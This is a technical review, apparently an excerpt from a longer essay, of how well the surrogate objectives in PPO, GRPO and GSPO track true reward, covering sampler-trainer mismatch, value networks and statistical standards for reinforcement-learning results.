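The worst-case theory is correspondingly weak. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers answers of 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token. The classical bound then allows the surrogate to be wrong by 1,677. If the divergence summed over the answer is only 0.01, the paper's best bound lowers this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with more detailed information about the probabilities. The reward cannot change by more than 1, so even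 these bounds are too loose to be useful for an ordinary update.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward, with a penalty that does not grow with the square of the answer's length. The penalty is subtracted from the surrogate's gain and equals 4 times the largest reward times the total change in token probabilities, summed over the answer. The surrogate's gain is at most half this penalty, so the bound can never guarantee an improvement.

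### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

In large-scale training, one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients. Zheng and colleagues therefore split the token ratio into two factors:

(new policy in the trainer) / (old policy in the sampler) = (old policy in the trainer / old policy in the sampler) × (new policy in the trainer / old policy in the trainer)

The last factor measures staleness, or how far the policy has moved since it generated the answers. It grows when a team takes several gradient steps on one batch, or when an earlier version of the model began an answer. The other factor differs from 1 when the two programs compute different probabilities, which they often do because they use different low-level code and sometimes different numerical precision. The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many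 subnetworks, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts and change the probabilities abruptly.

The original GRPO includes only the staleness factor. At the first gradient step this factor is exactly 1, even if the policy that generated the answers differs slightly from the one the gradient assumes. The surrogate's gradient can therefore be wrong even at the starting point, where it should be correct according to the theory from robot control.

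Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using 4,096 maths problems. To make the test hard, they ran the sampler with 8-bit numbers and the trainer with 16-bit numbers. Each gradient step used 1,024 answers, 16 for each of 64 prompts. With a single step per batch, no samples were stale, so any effect of the correction came from the software mismatch. Training with the full ratio scored best and was the most stable. Without the correction, training collapsed quickly and the model's token choices became much less varied. Dividing each answer's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the scores. It also changes the gradient at the old policy, since each token of a 10,000-token answer then counts a tenth as much as a token of a 1,000-token answer.

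The team concluded that only objectives which match the reward to first order improve stability and performance. Their test of rollout routing replay, which makes the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts, complicates this conclusion. Replay brought the trainer's and sampler's probabilities closer together, but that was not enough to improve the corrected version or keep the uncorrected one from failing. They attribute this to replay changing the policy that the trainer is optimising.

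With two or four gradient steps per batch, training collapsed early if the team left out either clipping or routing replay. With eight, training stayed stable when the team replayed the sampler's choice of experts, but not when it replayed the trainer's own earlier choice. Stable runs reached similar peak scores regardless of the number of steps. These collapses are strong evidence that a bad surrogate can ruin a run. The team did not measure the reward before and after each update, so the results don't show how often a single update lowers the reward in a successful run.

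A single token can badly distort an update. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer, after a switch of experts, gives it 0.9, so the ratio is 900. If the answer was wrong, PPO's min keeps the unclipped term, and the token gets 900 times its normal weight. Zheng and colleagues cap the weight at 5. Li, Liu and colleagues instead discard the whole answer if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold, since one bad token makes the weight of the entire answer unreliable. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compared the sampler and trainer with identical parameters and found that the ratio fluctuates most for rare tokens, while the difference in probability stays small. Its method uses the change in probability to decide which updates to block, and on a 30-billion-parameter model it beat GRPO even without routing replay.

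### One ratio for the whole answer

A different response is to move the ratio and the clipping to the level of the reward. Qwen introduced group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) in 2025 and used it to train its Qwen3 models. GSPO gives each answer y a single ratio,

s = (π(y) / π_old(y))^(1/|y|),

where |y| is the number of tokens, and clips the answer as a whole. In Qwen's comparison on a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO learned more efficiently than GRPO and did not need routing replay, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

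The root makes s the geometric mean of the token ratios, whereas the exact formula requires their product. For 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.001 each, the exact weight is 2.72 and s is 1.001. GSPO therefore also maximises a surrogate objective. *HISPO* (2026) gives GSPO's gradient, which is divided by the length of the answer. At the old policy, this is the same length-normalised gradient that Zheng and colleagues, several of whom also developed GSPO, later found to be biased and to give lower scores.

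So GSPO's advantage probably doesn't come from a more exact correction. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with and without the answer-level weights, while keeping the answer-level clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped, as one would expect if s stays so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes little. Most of GSPO's advantage would then come from the clipping, which leaves out answers whose probability has drifted too far.

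*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a common ratio hides differences between tokens, and that the tight clipping GSPO often needs can slow learning. Token ratios, by contrast, each rest on one sampled token. On average, one sample still gives the right correction for the choice of that token, but it adds noise that builds up over long answers. Dia (2026), in *Variational Proximal Policy Optimization*, overstates this problem by arguing that relying on one sample means token ratios fail to correct the distribution at all.

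### What GRPO climbs

Even with one gradient step per batch and perfectly matched software, GRPO performs gradient ascent on a function other than the average reward. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derives this function. Let ρ be the model's success rate on a prompt, g₊ the average of ∇ log π(y) over correct answers, and g₋ the average over wrong ones.

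1. The gradient of the success rate is ∇ρ = ρ g₊. The average of ∇ log π over all answers is zero, so ρ g₊ + (1 − ρ) g₋ = 0. Together these give ∇ρ = ρ(1 − ρ)(g₊ − g₋).
2. In a large group, GRPO's advantage is √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for a correct answer and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for a wrong one. Weighting these by how often each kind occurs gives a gradient of √(ρ(1 − ρ)) (g₊ − g₋).
3. This equals ∇ρ / √(ρ(1 − ρ)), and 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)) is the derivative of 2·arcsin(√ρ).

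GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on 2·arcsin(√ρ), averaged over prompts. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.28 to this function, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.20, though both add 0.1 to the reward. This happens because GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's group. PPO on robots often divides advantages by a standard deviation too, but it uses one number for the whole batch, which rescales the gradient without changing how much each state counts relative to the others.

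An update can raise GRPO's objective while lowering the average reward. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers it on a medium one from 0.5 to 0.38. The average reward falls from 0.30 to 0.29, but GRPO's objective rises because it gains 0.284 on the hard prompt and loses only 0.242 on the medium one. More data would not change this. A policy that solves every prompt maximizes both functions, so the conflict matters only where the model has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others.

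The formula holds for large groups. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, warns that people often confuse the objective that a method climbs in expectation with the updates that finite groups produce. The difference is large for very hard prompts. At a success rate of 0.01, a group of 16 contains no correct answer 85 per cent of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from it. The table shows how strongly GRPO weights the gradient of the success rate, where 1 would be the weight for climbing the average reward:

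| Success rate | Very large group | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

With 16 answers, GRPO thus weights the hardest prompts in the table about twice as much as the medium ones, not five times as much. The derivation also leaves out clipping and division by answer length, so GRPO as people usually run it optimizes yet another objective. A close relative, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each answer with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that RLOO optimizes ρ itself.

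### What the value network learns from text

PPO could in principle do better than GRPO by identifying which parts of an answer raised or lowered its reward. That requires a value network whose predictions rise or fall as a partial answer becomes more or less likely to succeed. VinePPO, introduced in 2024, replaces the network's predictions at points inside an answer with the average reward of several new continuations sampled from each point. According to Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, this assigns credit more accurately but requires a lot of computation as answers grow longer. Later studies use the same kind of average to check the network's predictions.

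In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the value of about 5,000 partial answers to 1,000 maths problems, using 20 continuations for each. They then trained a value network on answers from a frozen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On partial answers it had not seen, the network's average error was 0.161. Using the group's average reward, as GRPO does, gave an error of 0.164, and the two predictions were nearly identical for most partial answers. The two methods are still clearly close even though part of each error comes from the measurement, since 20 continuations can miss the true value by about 0.09 on average when the chance of success is 50%.

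The training target suggests why. With γ = λ = 1, the network has to predict the final reward R at every token of an answer, so the target never changes within the answer. Li, Yan and colleagues split the squared error for one answer into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (average of vₜ − R)² + variance of vₜ within the answer

The last term penalises any change in the prediction over the course of the answer. This penalty cannot be the full explanation, because with unlimited data the squared error is still lowest at the true values. But a long answer supplies thousands of nearly identical training examples and only one outcome. Li, Yan and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens also push the network's parameters in almost the same direction, which makes their predictions more alike.

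Training the value network on only three well-separated tokens per answer reduced its error by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at points 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through the answer. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also solved more problems after training. The same weakness appears outside language. In FrozenLake, a small maze task where the true values are known, the value network's predictions became flatter and less accurate as the maze grew.

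A flat value network still provides some useful information. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) found that near the end of an answer, PPO's network could pick the better of two partial answers 78 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. It was much worse at finding the best one in a set, scoring about 15 per cent on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A redesigned network scored 94 per cent on the first test and 50 per cent on the second. PPO's network therefore learns more about which answers are going well than one would expect from Chen and colleagues' small model, but it misses much of what happens within each answer.

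*TPPO* (2026) shows how this affects the advantages. At γ = λ = 1, a token's advantage is R minus the predicted value before it. Suppose a good step in a correct answer (R = 1) raises the true value from 0.3 to 0.7, while the network's prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Accurate values would give an advantage of 0.7 before the step and 0.3 after it, but the network's predictions give 0.5 and 0.6, which reverses the order.

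At λ = 1, the predictions serve only as a baseline, so such errors add noise to the gradient at the old policy but no bias. At λ = 0.95, the setting in the 2018 robot study, a network that predicts the same value at every token does more harm. All the one-step errors are zero except the last, so the advantage 100 tokens before the end is 0.6 per cent of the final one, and the early part of a long answer gets almost no signal. This fits a result that Chen and colleagues cite from DeepSeek's R1 model, where PPO did better with λ = 1 than with 0.95.

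Zheng and colleagues left out value networks because they found reliable ones "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to build at scale. This hurts performance less for language models than it did for robots, which earned almost ten times less reward without a baseline, because a language model can answer the same prompt as often as needed, and the average reward across a group of answers is already a reasonable baseline.

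### Lower noise from a frozen distribution

In November 2026, *The Cost of Mismatch* gave another account of what a surrogate buys. It concerns zeroth-order training, which saves memory by never computing a gradient directly. Instead, one shifts the parameters by a small distance μ in a random direction u, measures the objective before and after, and estimates the slope from the difference:

[F(θ + μu) − F(θ)] / μ

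To measure the true reward, each policy must generate its own answers. This makes the sampling errors of the two measurements independent, and dividing by μ magnifies them, so the variance of the estimate grows as 1/μ². On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, cutting μ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the variance from 230 to 2.4 million. For an objective defined on a fixed set of answers, the variance stayed around 0.02 to 0.03 when both measurements used the same answers, but rose as steeply as for the true reward when they used different ones.

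Reusing answers therefore removes most of the noise, but it keeps the distribution they come from fixed. *The Cost of Mismatch* splits the change in the true objective into the change measured on the reused answers and a remainder, which arises because the new policy would have written different answers. Training that ignores the remainder optimizes a different objective. Weighting each whole answer by its probability ratio between the new and old policies would correct for this, but the average squared weight can grow exponentially with answer length.

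PPO and GRPO make the same tradeoff, but it may matter less for them than one would expect from the argument. If the sampler and the trainer assign the same probabilities, their ratios make the surrogate's gradient correct at the old policy, so the remainder has no first-order effect. In the two-state task, moving p from 0.1 to 0.101 raises the surrogate by 0.0006, and the remainder reduces that gain by only 0.000002. An ordinary gradient also doesn't involve dividing by μ.

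The paper's training runs test the benefit of sharing answers between paired measurements, but not how far the surrogate diverges from the true reward. A model trained on grade-school maths with a zeroth-order version of GRPO started at 52.2 per cent and reached 59.0 when paired measurements shared their answers. When they did not, it peaked at 53.1 and ended at 44.8. Both versions optimised the frozen surrogate, with one run each, and no run optimised the true reward for comparison.

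### What carries over from the robots

The mathematics of the surrogate applies to text as well as to robots, but the training conditions are very different, as they were for Zheng and colleagues' language model and Ilyas and colleagues' robots.

| | Robots, 2018 | Language model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random network | Pretrained and fine-tuned model |
| Longest episode | About 1,000 steps | 32,768 tokens |
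| Episodes per batch | About 2 to 70 | 1,024 to 8,192 |
| Gradient steps per batch | About 320 | 1 to 8 |

The larger number of episodes should make each estimate less noisy, although the episodes cover far fewer prompts than answers, and noise still dominates the gradient in some language-model training. Taking so few gradient steps should also reduce the risk of overlong updates, which are the leading explanation for PPO's failure with a million state-action pairs. But a small number of steps doesn't guarantee stability. Without clipping, the 30-billion-parameter model collapsed with only two steps per batch.

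Results from early in robot training, when the surrogate and the reward still agreed, are hard to apply to language models, which start out pretrained. A pretrained model already solves some of its problems and gives many of its tokens a probability near 1, so it may resemble a partly trained robot more than an untrained one, though nobody has established which comparison is closer.

The roughness of the reward should matter less for single-turn problems. They have no physics simulator to magnify small errors, and J is a finite sum of answer probabilities times rewards, so J is smooth wherever the network's probabilities are smooth, though it can still be steep. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because a small parameter change can switch experts and make the probabilities jump. Tasks with many turns or outside tools again involve an environment that the model does not control.

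No published study appears to have repeated the 2018 landscape comparison on a language model. The closest method is RandOpt, which *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) builds on. RandOpt adds random noise to a pretrained model's weights and scores each altered copy on a small set of tasks. This samples the true reward around the starting point, but it uses random directions and doesn't compare the reward with a surrogate.

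Comparing policies along the update itself would be feasible for a single step. If about half the answers are correct, 80,000 answers from each of two policies give a standard error of 0.25 percentage points on the difference, which is enough to detect a fall of one point. Those 160,000 answers are about 156 times the 1,024 in one of Zheng and colleagues' gradient steps, whereas each point in the robot plots took roughly as much simulation as a whole training run.

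## How should the gap change the reading of reported results?

A high score in evaluation runs shows that a trained agent performs well, even if the surrogate was misleading during training. Evaluation runs measure the true reward J directly, so a policy that averages 3,000 points on Walker2d over many fresh episodes has an expected reward of about 3,000. The score doesn't show that the agent learned in the way its algorithm's theory describes, and the surrogate gap gives reason to doubt that it did.

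Most papers on new algorithms also need the second inference. If a paper introduces a new clipping rule and reports higher scores, readers will credit the rule. This is justified only if the rule is the only difference between the agents and there are enough training runs to exclude luck.

### Separating PPO's step from its code

Engstrom and colleagues made such a comparison for PPO and TRPO. They list nine optimisations in standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely describes. The code scales and clips the rewards, normalises and clips the states, and gradually lowers the learning rate. It also uses a particular network initialisation and activation function, limits the length of the gradient, and clips changes in the value network's predictions. Most of these optimisations would work equally well with TRPO.

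The team therefore tested both algorithms with and without them. PPO-M is PPO without the optimisations, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. Each average rests on at least 80 trained agents, and the brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO-M | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
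| TRPO+ | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 1,030 (979–1,083) |
| TRPO | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 586 (576–596) |

In the usual comparison, standard PPO scores 501 points higher than plain TRPO on Walker2d. Without the optimisations, PPO scores slightly lower than TRPO on that task.

Engstrom and colleagues summarise the results with two measures. The average algorithmic improvement is the larger of the gap between PPO and TRPO+ and the gap between PPO-M and TRPO. The average code-level improvement is the larger of the gap between PPO and PPO-M and the gap between TRPO+ and TRPO.

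| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average algorithmic improvement | 242 | 99 | 224 |
| Average code-level improvement | 557 | 421 | 444 |

Despite their names, both measures are maximums, and neither shows which side scored higher. This hides a reversal on Humanoid, where PPO-M beats TRPO by 88 points but TRPO+ beats PPO by 224. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison. So the paper's statement that the core algorithm "does not seem to have a significant impact on reward" is wrong for Humanoid, where switching from PPO to TRPO+ gains more than the 132 points the optimisations add to PPO.

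Averaging the two gaps, with their signs, gives a fairer summary:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the optimisations | +408 | +397 | +288 |
| Using PPO's step instead of TRPO's | +93 | +73 | −68 |

In each column, the two effects add up to standard PPO's lead over plain TRPO. The optimisations account for more than 80 per cent of that lead on Walker2d and Hopper, and on Humanoid their effect is larger than the lead itself. The paper's main conclusion, that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO comes from optimisations in the code, therefore holds.

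The comparison does not isolate a single difference, though. Engstrom and colleagues took standard PPO's optimisations from OpenAI's public code but searched for the best combination for TRPO+. They also let TRPO+'s KL limit change during training. Part of its 224-point lead on Humanoid may come from this extra tuning.

In a separate test on Walker2d and Humanoid, the team tried all 16 combinations of four optimisations in PPO, training five agents per combination at its best learning rate. Reward scaling, a falling learning rate and special initialisation each made a clear difference. A falling learning rate shortens PPO's steps late in training, which is when the surrogate was least reliable in the 2018 landscapes. Its effect is therefore consistent with the idea that overlong steps cause the gap, but final scores can't confirm it.

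### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping. This version, PPO-NoClip, averaged 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. They concluded that clipping "is not necessary to achieve high performance".

The Humanoid result supports them, since standard PPO scored 806. But PPO-NoClip trailed standard PPO by 425 points on Walker2d, about twice the margin of error for the difference, and by 142 on Hopper, which is borderline. PPO-NoClip's lead of 132 points over PPO-M on Walker2d is within the margin of error, so the data don't establish the paper's claim that it beats PPO-M on every task.

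PPO-NoClip also had an advantage in tuning, because the team searched for its best optimisations. The policy learning rate they found was 0.00002 on Humanoid, compared with 0.00015 for standard PPO, and five to six times lower than PPO's on the other two tasks. With the clip removed, the lower learning rate still restrained the policy, which may be why PPO-NoClip learned well while the unclipped surrogate did badly in the original PPO experiments.

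On Humanoid, training with clipping and a higher learning rate gave nearly the same score as training without clipping and with a much lower learning rate, so a reader can't tell from the scores alone what kept the steps short enough.

### How much scores vary between training runs

Averages over 80 agents are unusual. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement-learning papers in one review used five random seeds or fewer. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights.

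In their review *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. The p-value probably exaggerates the difference, because the test used points along learning curves, which depend on one another, and because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. Still, five runs were clearly too few to rank two methods reliably on this task.

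The choice of code mattered even more. With the same settings, TRPO averaged 1,939 on HalfCheetah in its original code, 834 in a second implementation and 205 in OpenAI's. The standard errors were between 140 and 317, so the gap between the first and last results is unlikely to be due to chance.

Henderson and colleagues also changed the size of PPO's policy network. On Hopper, a network with hidden layers of 64 units scored 2,790, while one with layers of 400 and 300 units scored 61. The larger network's updates had an average KL divergence about 33 times as high. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a large network may need a different learning rate or clipping range. The KL measurement suggests that the larger network scored poorly because its updates were too large. From the score alone, a reader could not rule out that large networks don't suit Hopper.

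The confidence intervals of Engstrom and colleagues show how little five runs can establish. If each average comes from 80 agents, individual PPO runs on Walker2d have a standard deviation of about 610 points, and TRPO+ runs one of about 340. With five runs of each, PPO's 242-point lead would reverse by chance 22 per cent of the time. The standard formula for the number of runs per method is

n ≈ 15.7 (σ/Δ)²,

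where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect. It gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. (If the two methods vary by different amounts, σ² is the average of their variances.) Detecting the 557-point gap between PPO and PPO-M would take about 19 runs of each, and detecting PPO's lead over TRPO+ would take 67.

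Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined this problem on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with two to three hours of play each. They trained five algorithms 100 times each and drew smaller sets from those runs. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs, but a reliable median score required 50 to 100. Detecting a real improvement of 25 per cent from medians took about 25 runs.

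Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs and needs fewer runs than the median. This average can hide failures caused by the surrogate gap because it discards the worst quarter of the scores. An algorithm whose updates ruin one run in five may therefore look as good as one that never fails. They also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each value, which would show the failures.

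"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" estimated how often a method would beat the one it was reported to improve on in Procgen, a set of 16 games, if the game and one run of each method were picked at random. For several published improvements, the estimate was only 50 to 70 per cent. A small but real improvement also wins only slightly more than half of such comparisons, so these figures don't mean that the claims had a 30 to 50 per cent chance of being false.

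Practice has improved somewhat. According to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), 5 to 20 runs are now standard, although reproducibility remains a concern. Scores from only a few runs are still unreliable when each run either succeeds or fails outright. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to invent learning algorithms, one algorithm scored −178.6 on MountainCar over three runs and −144.9 over ten. Each run on this task either reaches the goal and scores about −130 or fails and scores exactly −200, and two of the three runs happened to fail.

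The same paper shows the effect of reporting a winner's best score. The algorithms had beaten many other candidates, partly through luck, and seven of nine scored lower when the researchers trained them again.

### Re-evaluating language-model results

Reinforcement learning for language models has the same problems, plus extra noise in the tests. AIME, a popular benchmark from a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each and found that the random choice of tokens alone could change a model's AIME score by up to 15 points.

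They then retested published models under common settings, averaging ten tests on AIME. These are some of the models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before the extra training | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

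Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent. DeepScaleR's gain was real and held up on the newer questions. Reinforcement learning also clearly helped models that had not already been trained on worked solutions. One such model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 64.3 to 79.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The re-evaluation therefore contradicts particular claims without showing that reinforcement learning fails in general.

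Testing one trained model on thousands of questions can't show whether training it again would give the same result. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that these questions are repeated measurements of a single training run, so they cannot replace a second run.

When researchers repeat the training, the results often vary little. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs each averaged between 49.5 and 50.2 per cent over six benchmarks, and three runs of a PPO variant each averaged between 50.4 and 51.2. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points over three runs. Its new method beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points, with every seed and at both model sizes. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 at 7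 billion.

With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a one-point gain takes only four runs per method by this formula. But the number of runs needed depends on the task and the measure. If the standard deviation were 5 points, a 5-point gain would need 16 runs per method and a 2-point gain about 98. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model exceeded the effect of every change to the data or the training recipe.

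A conclusion can depend on the seed, as a comparison in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows. The paper introduces a variant of GRPO and tests it on AIME with three seeds. When the model has one attempt per question, the variant leads 8.6 per cent to 7.6 per cent with the seed used in the main experiment, but is slightly behind with the other two. When the model has 256 attempts and only one has to be correct, the variant leads by 2.3 to 4.4 points with all three seeds, which is much stronger evidence.

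### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Extra runs reduce the effect of luck but don't correct a faulty comparison. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case that parallels the work of Engstrom and colleagues. Several papers had reported that mixing supervised and reinforcement learning beats the usual order, in which a model first imitates worked solutions and then learns from rewards. The supervised baselines in those papers came from software with two bugs. When the software processed a batch in parts, the more serious bug passed only the first part's gradient to the optimiser. The other bug averaged the errors incorrectly.

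Fixing both bugs raised the supervised baseline of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.3 to 54.0 per cent. When reinforcement learning followed supervised training, as is usual, the model averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, ahead of the best mixed method at 53.2. Most scores for the mixed methods come from the original papers, and one of those methods led on questions outside mathematics. The buggy baseline varied by only 0.8 points between runs, so repeating it would have given a narrow error bar around a score that was nearly six points too low.

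Testing conditions can also lower a baseline score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most of them reported starting scores well below those from standard evaluations. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reports that training with random rewards improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 21.4 points on MATH-500, from a starting score of about 49. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 for the same untrained model. Most of the gain might therefore come from learning the answer format that the test expected. But better test settings could also raise the trained model's score, so both models would have to be tested under the same settings to find out.

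Whatever its true size, a gain from random rewards can't come from optimizing the reward, because random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues show how an algorithm can still change a model's behaviour. They tested a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. Plain policy-gradient training behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action was already more likely. If a model's most likely answers tend to be correct, this drift would raise its score even with random rewards.

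### What a paper could measure

A few measurements would show whether an algorithm's updates work as they should in theory. The most direct one compares the change in the surrogate with the change in the true reward for individual updates.

Suppose a team picks 20 updates spread over a Humanoid training run. For each, it runs 1,000 fresh episodes with the old policy and 1,000 with the new one. At about 100 steps per episode, this takes 4 million steps in total, four times as many as a training run of one million. The old policy's episodes also supply the fresh batch for checking the surrogate that the 2018 landscapes lacked:

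| Surrogate on the training batch | Surrogate on fresh data | True reward | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The update worked as intended |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Falls | The update fitted noise in the batch |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The step was too long, or the advantages or discounting misled it |

Counting the updates after which the measured reward fell can be misleading, because the measurements are noisy. If the total reward of an episode has a standard deviation of 100 points, the measured change has a standard error of 4.5. Even if every update raised the reward by 0.6 points, roughly the average gain on Humanoid, about 45 per cent would appear to lower it. Splitting the episodes into two halves helps identify real drops without requiring more episodes. An update that really lowers the reward should tend to show a drop in both halves, while a chance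 result usually won't.

A paper could also use the same fresh data to report how far each update moved the policy, measured by the average KL divergence and the share of probability ratios beyond the clipping range. If it skips the reward measurements, this takes one extra batch of 2,048 pairs per update, so checking 20 updates would add 4 per cent to a one-million-step run. These figures would expose a problem like the 33-fold increase that Henderson and colleagues found. They would also help with the last row of the table, since a fall in reward after a large KL divergence suggests that the step was too large, and a fall after a small one points to a problem with the advantages or the discounting.

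Comparing the gradients from ten separate batches, as in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, shows how noisy the updates are, but not whether the value network biases them all. Doing this at four checkpoints takes about 82,000 state-action pairs, or 8 per cent of a one-million-step run. A reference gradient from ten million pairs would need as many samples as ten runs at each checkpoint, and it is mostly unnecessary, because the square root of the average cosine similarity between batch gradients approximates their cosine similarity to the noise-free gradient.

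A comparison across batch sizes requires the most computation of any measurement. With 490 updates per run, one run at each of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 pairs per update would take about 21 million steps in total. Each size also needs its own learning rate, because the best step size depends on the noise. Trying three learning rates at each size, with five seeds for each, brings the total to about 315 million steps for one algorithm. This is a lot for a single simulated robot but feasible on simulators that run thousands of copies at once.

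The comparison would show whether a method's advantage depends on scarce data, as PPO's lead over GRPO did in several control tasks. It would also test whether many of the sensitivity problems Henderson and colleagues reported disappear with larger samples, as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever claimed in a 2018 talk, according to *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. If a new objective beats PPO at 2,048 pairs but not at 32,768, it probably helps mainly by handling noise better. If it still leads at 32,768, it more likely handles long steps or biased advantages better, and the measurements on single updates can help tell which.

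Publishing the score of every training run takes almost no effort and lets others redo the statistics. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with supervised training on a model's own correct answers, and provides its code, per-seed results, and a preregistered analysis plan. Such a plan makes it harder to choose the most flattering benchmark or number of attempts after seeing the scores.
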